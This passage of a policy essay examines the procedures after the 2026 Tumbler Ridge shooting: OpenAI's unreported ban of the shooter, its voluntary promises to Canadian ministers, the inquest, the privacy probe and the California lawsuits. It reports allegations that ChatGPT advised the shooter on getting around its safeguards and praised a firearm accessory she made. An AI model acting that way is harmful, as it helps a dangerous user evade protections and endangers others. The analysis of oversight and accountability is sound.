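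A developer could put everything damaging into the protected document and then claim that all of it is secret. American hospitals already have trouble with the boundary between protected and unprotected material, and Ohira and colleagues note that state courts don't apply the federal protection uniformly. An AI law would need to provide that a record doesn't become confidential because the developer copied it into a report. It would also need the duty to keep records, since a right to the facts is useless once the developer has deleted them. Protection should lapse if the report is late or knowingly false.

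The regulator could then publish the names of the developer and the model, what failed and what the developer has changed, but nothing that identifies the person who died. The family should get more than the public, including the facts in the report and a dated list of existing records, so that their lawyer knows what to ask for.

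## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: several procedures applied to one case

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police. Since the shooting, the company has made promises to Canadian ministers, a coroner has ordered an inquest, a privacy commissioner has opened an investigation, and victims, families and the province have sued. None of these procedures has yet established whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

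### The ban and the second account

OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, but did not refer her. OpenAI says the account showed no "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral.

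Bélisle-Pipon (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that some reviewers wanted to go to the police. The province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation. Whether or not it is true, the classifier caught the messages and people read them, so better detection would not have changed what happened to this account. The outcome depended on the threshold and how the company applied it.

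Detection did fail later, when Van Rootselaar opened a second account and OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed it. The company found the account only after the police had named her, and then gave it to them.

On the day of the shooting, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Some reports give nine deaths because they include the shooter.

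### What OpenAI promised

Federal ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that they were disappointed. Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, sent the AI minister, Evan Solomon, a letter of explanation and promises. She wrote that the company had already made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user might be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. She said OpenAI would have referred the banned account under the new criteria.

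On 4 March Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by video. Most of Altman's commitments were already in the letter, but Solomon also announced that OpenAI would review accounts it had already flagged and report any that met the new criteria to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon wanted the review to cover every message flagged in the previous year. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm that scope when BetaKit asked.

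| Promise or request | Date in 2026 | Legal force | Who checks | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep improving the criteria for police referrals and be open about referrals | 26 February | Voluntary | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in part | OpenAI counts over 200 referrals from July to September, with no breakdown |
| Set up a direct contact point for Canadian police | 26 February, repeated 4 March | Voluntary | Nobody named | No public confirmation known |
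| Direct distressed users to local services | 26 February, repeated 4 March | Voluntary | Nobody named | No published test known |
| Get better at detecting banned users who return | 26 February | Voluntary | Nobody named at first | No published results known |
| Give the minister a report on the new detection systems | 4 March | Voluntary | Minister, with the institute's advice | No published report known |
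| Review earlier flagged accounts | 4 March, according to the minister | Voluntary | Nobody named; the RCMP would see only the cases referred | No published result known |
| Consider how to involve Canadian experts in reviewing high-risk cases | 4 March | Voluntary | Nobody named | No published outcome known |
| Review by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, at the minister's request | 4 March | Voluntary | Minister | Institute had access to the protocols by 10 April; no published report known |
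| Apologise to the town | Early March | Voluntary | Anyone can | Altman wrote to the town in the spring |

These commitments are all voluntary, although the ministers could have asked for an undertaking that a court would enforce. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI has fully kept only one of them, the apology, in which Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI may well have kept others. For example, a contact point for the police can be useful without being publicly announced.

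Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said in early September that OpenAI's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action for the people most affected" (Sharma, 2026). The statement was mainly about support for survivors and families, so it is not good evidence about whether OpenAI had changed its safeguards.

### Checking the police referrals

The only published figure on the promises comes from OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a blog's summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The product has more than 900 million weekly users, so that is about one referral for every 4.5 million of them. At that rate, the company is evidently not reporting every user who writes about violence.

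The total doesn't show how many referrals went to Canada, how many concerned a real danger, or how many similar cases OpenAI decided not to refer. There is also no earlier figure to compare it with. If the company had made 190 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, the new criteria would have changed very little.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) could fill some of these gaps. Solomon said on 10 April that it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). But CAISI's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes a body that funds research, tests models with foreign counterparts and gives guidance. It is not a regulator, and it could learn from the protocols what the threshold is but not how staff apply it, which was part of the dispute over Van Rootselaar's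 account. To learn that, the institute would need to read a sample of flagged conversations, including ones that OpenAI chose not to refer.

O'Leary's letter dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that the company had not answered when asked exactly when they took effect. If they were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to recently banned accounts as soon as they took effect, and by the company's own account Van Rootselaar's would have qualified. Nobody can know whether a referral would have stopped her. But a developer that lowers its threshold for danger should recheck its recent cases straight away, and an order or undertaking could easily require this.

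### The inquest

In early March, British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest into all nine deaths. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that the inquest will cover the role of AI, how the shooter got her weapons, whether state systems failed, and mental health services in remote areas. A jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public. The coroner does not have to wait for the police investigation to finish, and the inquest will be held ahead of others in the backlog.

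The inquest has a broader remit than the other procedures. A lawsuit is about whether OpenAI is liable, so each side has a reason to play down whatever doesn't help it. The inquest jury can consider the company, the police, the clinicians and the gun laws together, and recommend changes to any of them. OpenAI could decline to follow the jury's recommendations, as with other coroners' recommendations.

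The inquest has produced no recommendations so far, and there is no sign of a hearing date. The coroner may also struggle to get evidence. When the coroner announced the inquest, Sharma said she hoped OpenAI would take part and share what it knew. A British Columbia coroner has few ways to compel a company whose records and decision-makers are in California, and OpenAI had no Canadian office at the time.

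### The privacy commissioner's investigation

British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner is investigating OpenAI in connection with the shooting. A separate joint federal and provincial investigation of ChatGPT began in 2023, before the shooting, and ended in May 2026 with commitments on users' privacy.

In the newer investigation, the commissioner's office first asked OpenAI for information and then ordered it to produce certain documents. OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia for a judicial review of the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner announced the challenge on 27 October. OIPC's *Newsroom*, the office's list of announcements, showed no findings on the shooting by late November.

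A company is entitled to ask a court whether a regulator has exceeded its powers, and OpenAI may be right about some of the documents. But the challenge will delay the investigation for the months the court takes to decide, and if OpenAI wins, the commissioner will have to finish the investigation with less evidence.

### The lawsuits in California

Urquhart's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* (2026) reported that families had filed their first lawsuits by 29 April. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more at the start of September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of causing the new lawsuits by walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable.

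British Columbia's government announced its own suit on 21 September, in the US District Court in San Francisco. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, the province alleges that OpenAI was negligent and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That will be hard to prove because more than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting, and the province will have to show what the police would probably have done with a report about a teenager's violent messages. Officials have said that any money they win will support the town, including a new school to replace the one where the shooting happened. The money would not by itself change ChatGPT.

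OpenAI has argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), its main reason is that much of the evidence about causes is there, as are the victims, police officers, clinicians and school officials, whom a California court can't compel to testify. Sharma answered that the decision not to call the police was made in the United States. Both have a point, because most of the evidence about why the shooter did it is in Canada and most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew is in California. But OpenAI's argument would be more persuasive if the company were not also fighting a Canadian authority's order for documents.

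The company also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. In California, a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person may have to take steps to protect that person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reported that OpenAI denies having the same "special duty". The comparison with therapy is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge such threats, while OpenAI has never met its hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's new criteria also cover people who name no target, so the company now volunteers to report cases in which even a therapist might have no duty to warn.

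The plaintiffs can argue more narrowly that OpenAI took on a protective task when it reviewed the shooter's account and considered calling the police, though it decided against doing so. American courts sometimes hold that anyone who takes on such a task must do it with reasonable care. The plaintiffs also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooter. That claim concerns what ChatGPT wrote to her, so it could survive even if the judge finds that OpenAI had no duty to warn. The court has yet to rule on the company's arguments.

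### What the chatbot did

Bot Mutiny reported that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The company also accused the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. These numbers are a partial defence at best, because they don't show how often the chatbot gave her something it should have refused, and nobody has published the total number of prompts. They also suggest that she repeatedly asked for prohibited material. An important question for the trial is whether each refusal was recorded where a human reviewer could see it.

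The plaintiffs allege that updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI replied that after a run of safe answers she complained about the new version and said she would switch to another AI tool. OpenAI also said that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is right, stricter safeguards worked on one product but may have sent a dangerous user to another. It would also be harder to tell what influenced her in the last months before the shooting.

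The magazine *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards, and in November that the chatbot had praised a firearm accessory she had made. OpenAI's main legal argument is about whether the company owed anyone a duty, and doesn't depend on denying either report.

### Who may read the conversations

The province asked OpenAI for Van Rootselaar's chat history, and the company refused. "We should all be asking them why," Sharma told reporters in September. The public learned what some of the messages contained only because unnamed sources described them to *Mother Jones*.

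OpenAI gave reasons when it asked the California court to keep the conversations secret. On 3 December Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in the Northern District of California, rejected most of that request. Her ruling applies to the lawsuits there by victims, families and the province, in which both OpenAI and Altman are defendants. The Canadian Press reported how she dealt with each reason:

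- OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called this a "vague reference", and noted that no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month.
- It cited the continuing police investigation. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.
- It cited the US Stored Communications Act. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

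She also thought a blanket seal was particularly inappropriate because the press had already published so much. She ordered the release of the documents on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, and gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a narrow way to keep those sealed. Corley refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the case.

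This concerns what the public may read in papers already before the court, though some headlines presented it as an order to disclose the records. It doesn't require OpenAI to give anything to the coroner or the privacy commissioner, but both can read whatever the court releases.

The finding on the Stored Communications Act may matter more in the long run. Google relied on that Act when it withheld Leo Barber's data from a London coroner, and a chatbot developer might have expected to do the same. A coroner who receives such a refusal can now cite a federal ruling in reply. But other judges are free to disagree with Corley, and she decided only that OpenAI had failed to make its case, not that the Act can never protect a chatbot conversation.

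### Watching users or changing the product

Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, argues that the promises to Ottawa regulate the people who use AI instead of the AI. In his view, OpenAI will make the same private decisions as before but refer more cases to the police, which he calls "the same unaccountable architecture with a faster trigger". He warns that people in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could report them, and notes that nobody has studied this effect. He wants Parliament to set the threshold for referrals and an independent body to assess flagged conversations. He also wants rules on how developers design and test their models.

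Most of this criticism is fair. Only one promise in O'Leary's letter, to calm users down and point them to local help, concerns how the model itself behaves. The number of referrals so far is somewhat reassuring about the police, but not about how many private conversations OpenAI's staff read to choose 200.

OpenAI has announced changes to ChatGPT since the criticism in March. On 30 October it said that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and would be more cautious with anyone whose recent chats showed warning signs of violence. It also planned to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. Adam Raine's parents had asked for something similar in conversations about suicide methods. These changes are also voluntary, and the company said only that they would begin to appear within weeks.

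Other critics disagree about what the law should do. Eby called OpenAI's letter "cold comfort" and asked for a national minimum standard for reporting. He argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds when they face no consequences for missing them. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a lower compulsory reporting threshold could harm privacy, and that people would not want Google to monitor and report on their emails. The commentator Amber Mac answered that an email service is not designed to be agreeable and persuasive.

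Mac is right that a developer has more responsibility for a chatbot's replies than Google has for a stranger's email. That is a reason to regulate the replies, but it doesn't establish that the company should report more of what users write. Geist's worry about a low reporting threshold is therefore still reasonable. An independent body like the one Bélisle-Pipon proposes would partly address it, because its staff could reject a weak referral before police visited anyone.

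### Canadian law

When O'Leary wrote her letter, Canada's federal privacy law did not require companies to tell the police about a user's troubling behaviour, Global News reported. An earlier online harms bill had never become law. Solomon said new legislation on privacy and AI safety was coming, but that he would first give OpenAI a chance to explain what it was doing. *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that by 30 April the government had promised another online harms bill but had not decided whether it would cover chatbots. OpenAI's referral criteria therefore remained its own policy, which it could tighten or relax.

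Even a good law on reporting deaths would not have helped in June 2025, because nobody had died. The dispute over the banned account is about a duty to warn, which applies while the user is alive and may never hurt anyone, so it would need a separate law with a higher threshold.

A reporting duty could have applied after the shooting, but the American state laws would have helped little. California's SB 53 was in force by then and covers OpenAI, but the eight deaths and 27 injuries at Tumbler Ridge were too few to meet its threshold for a catastrophe.
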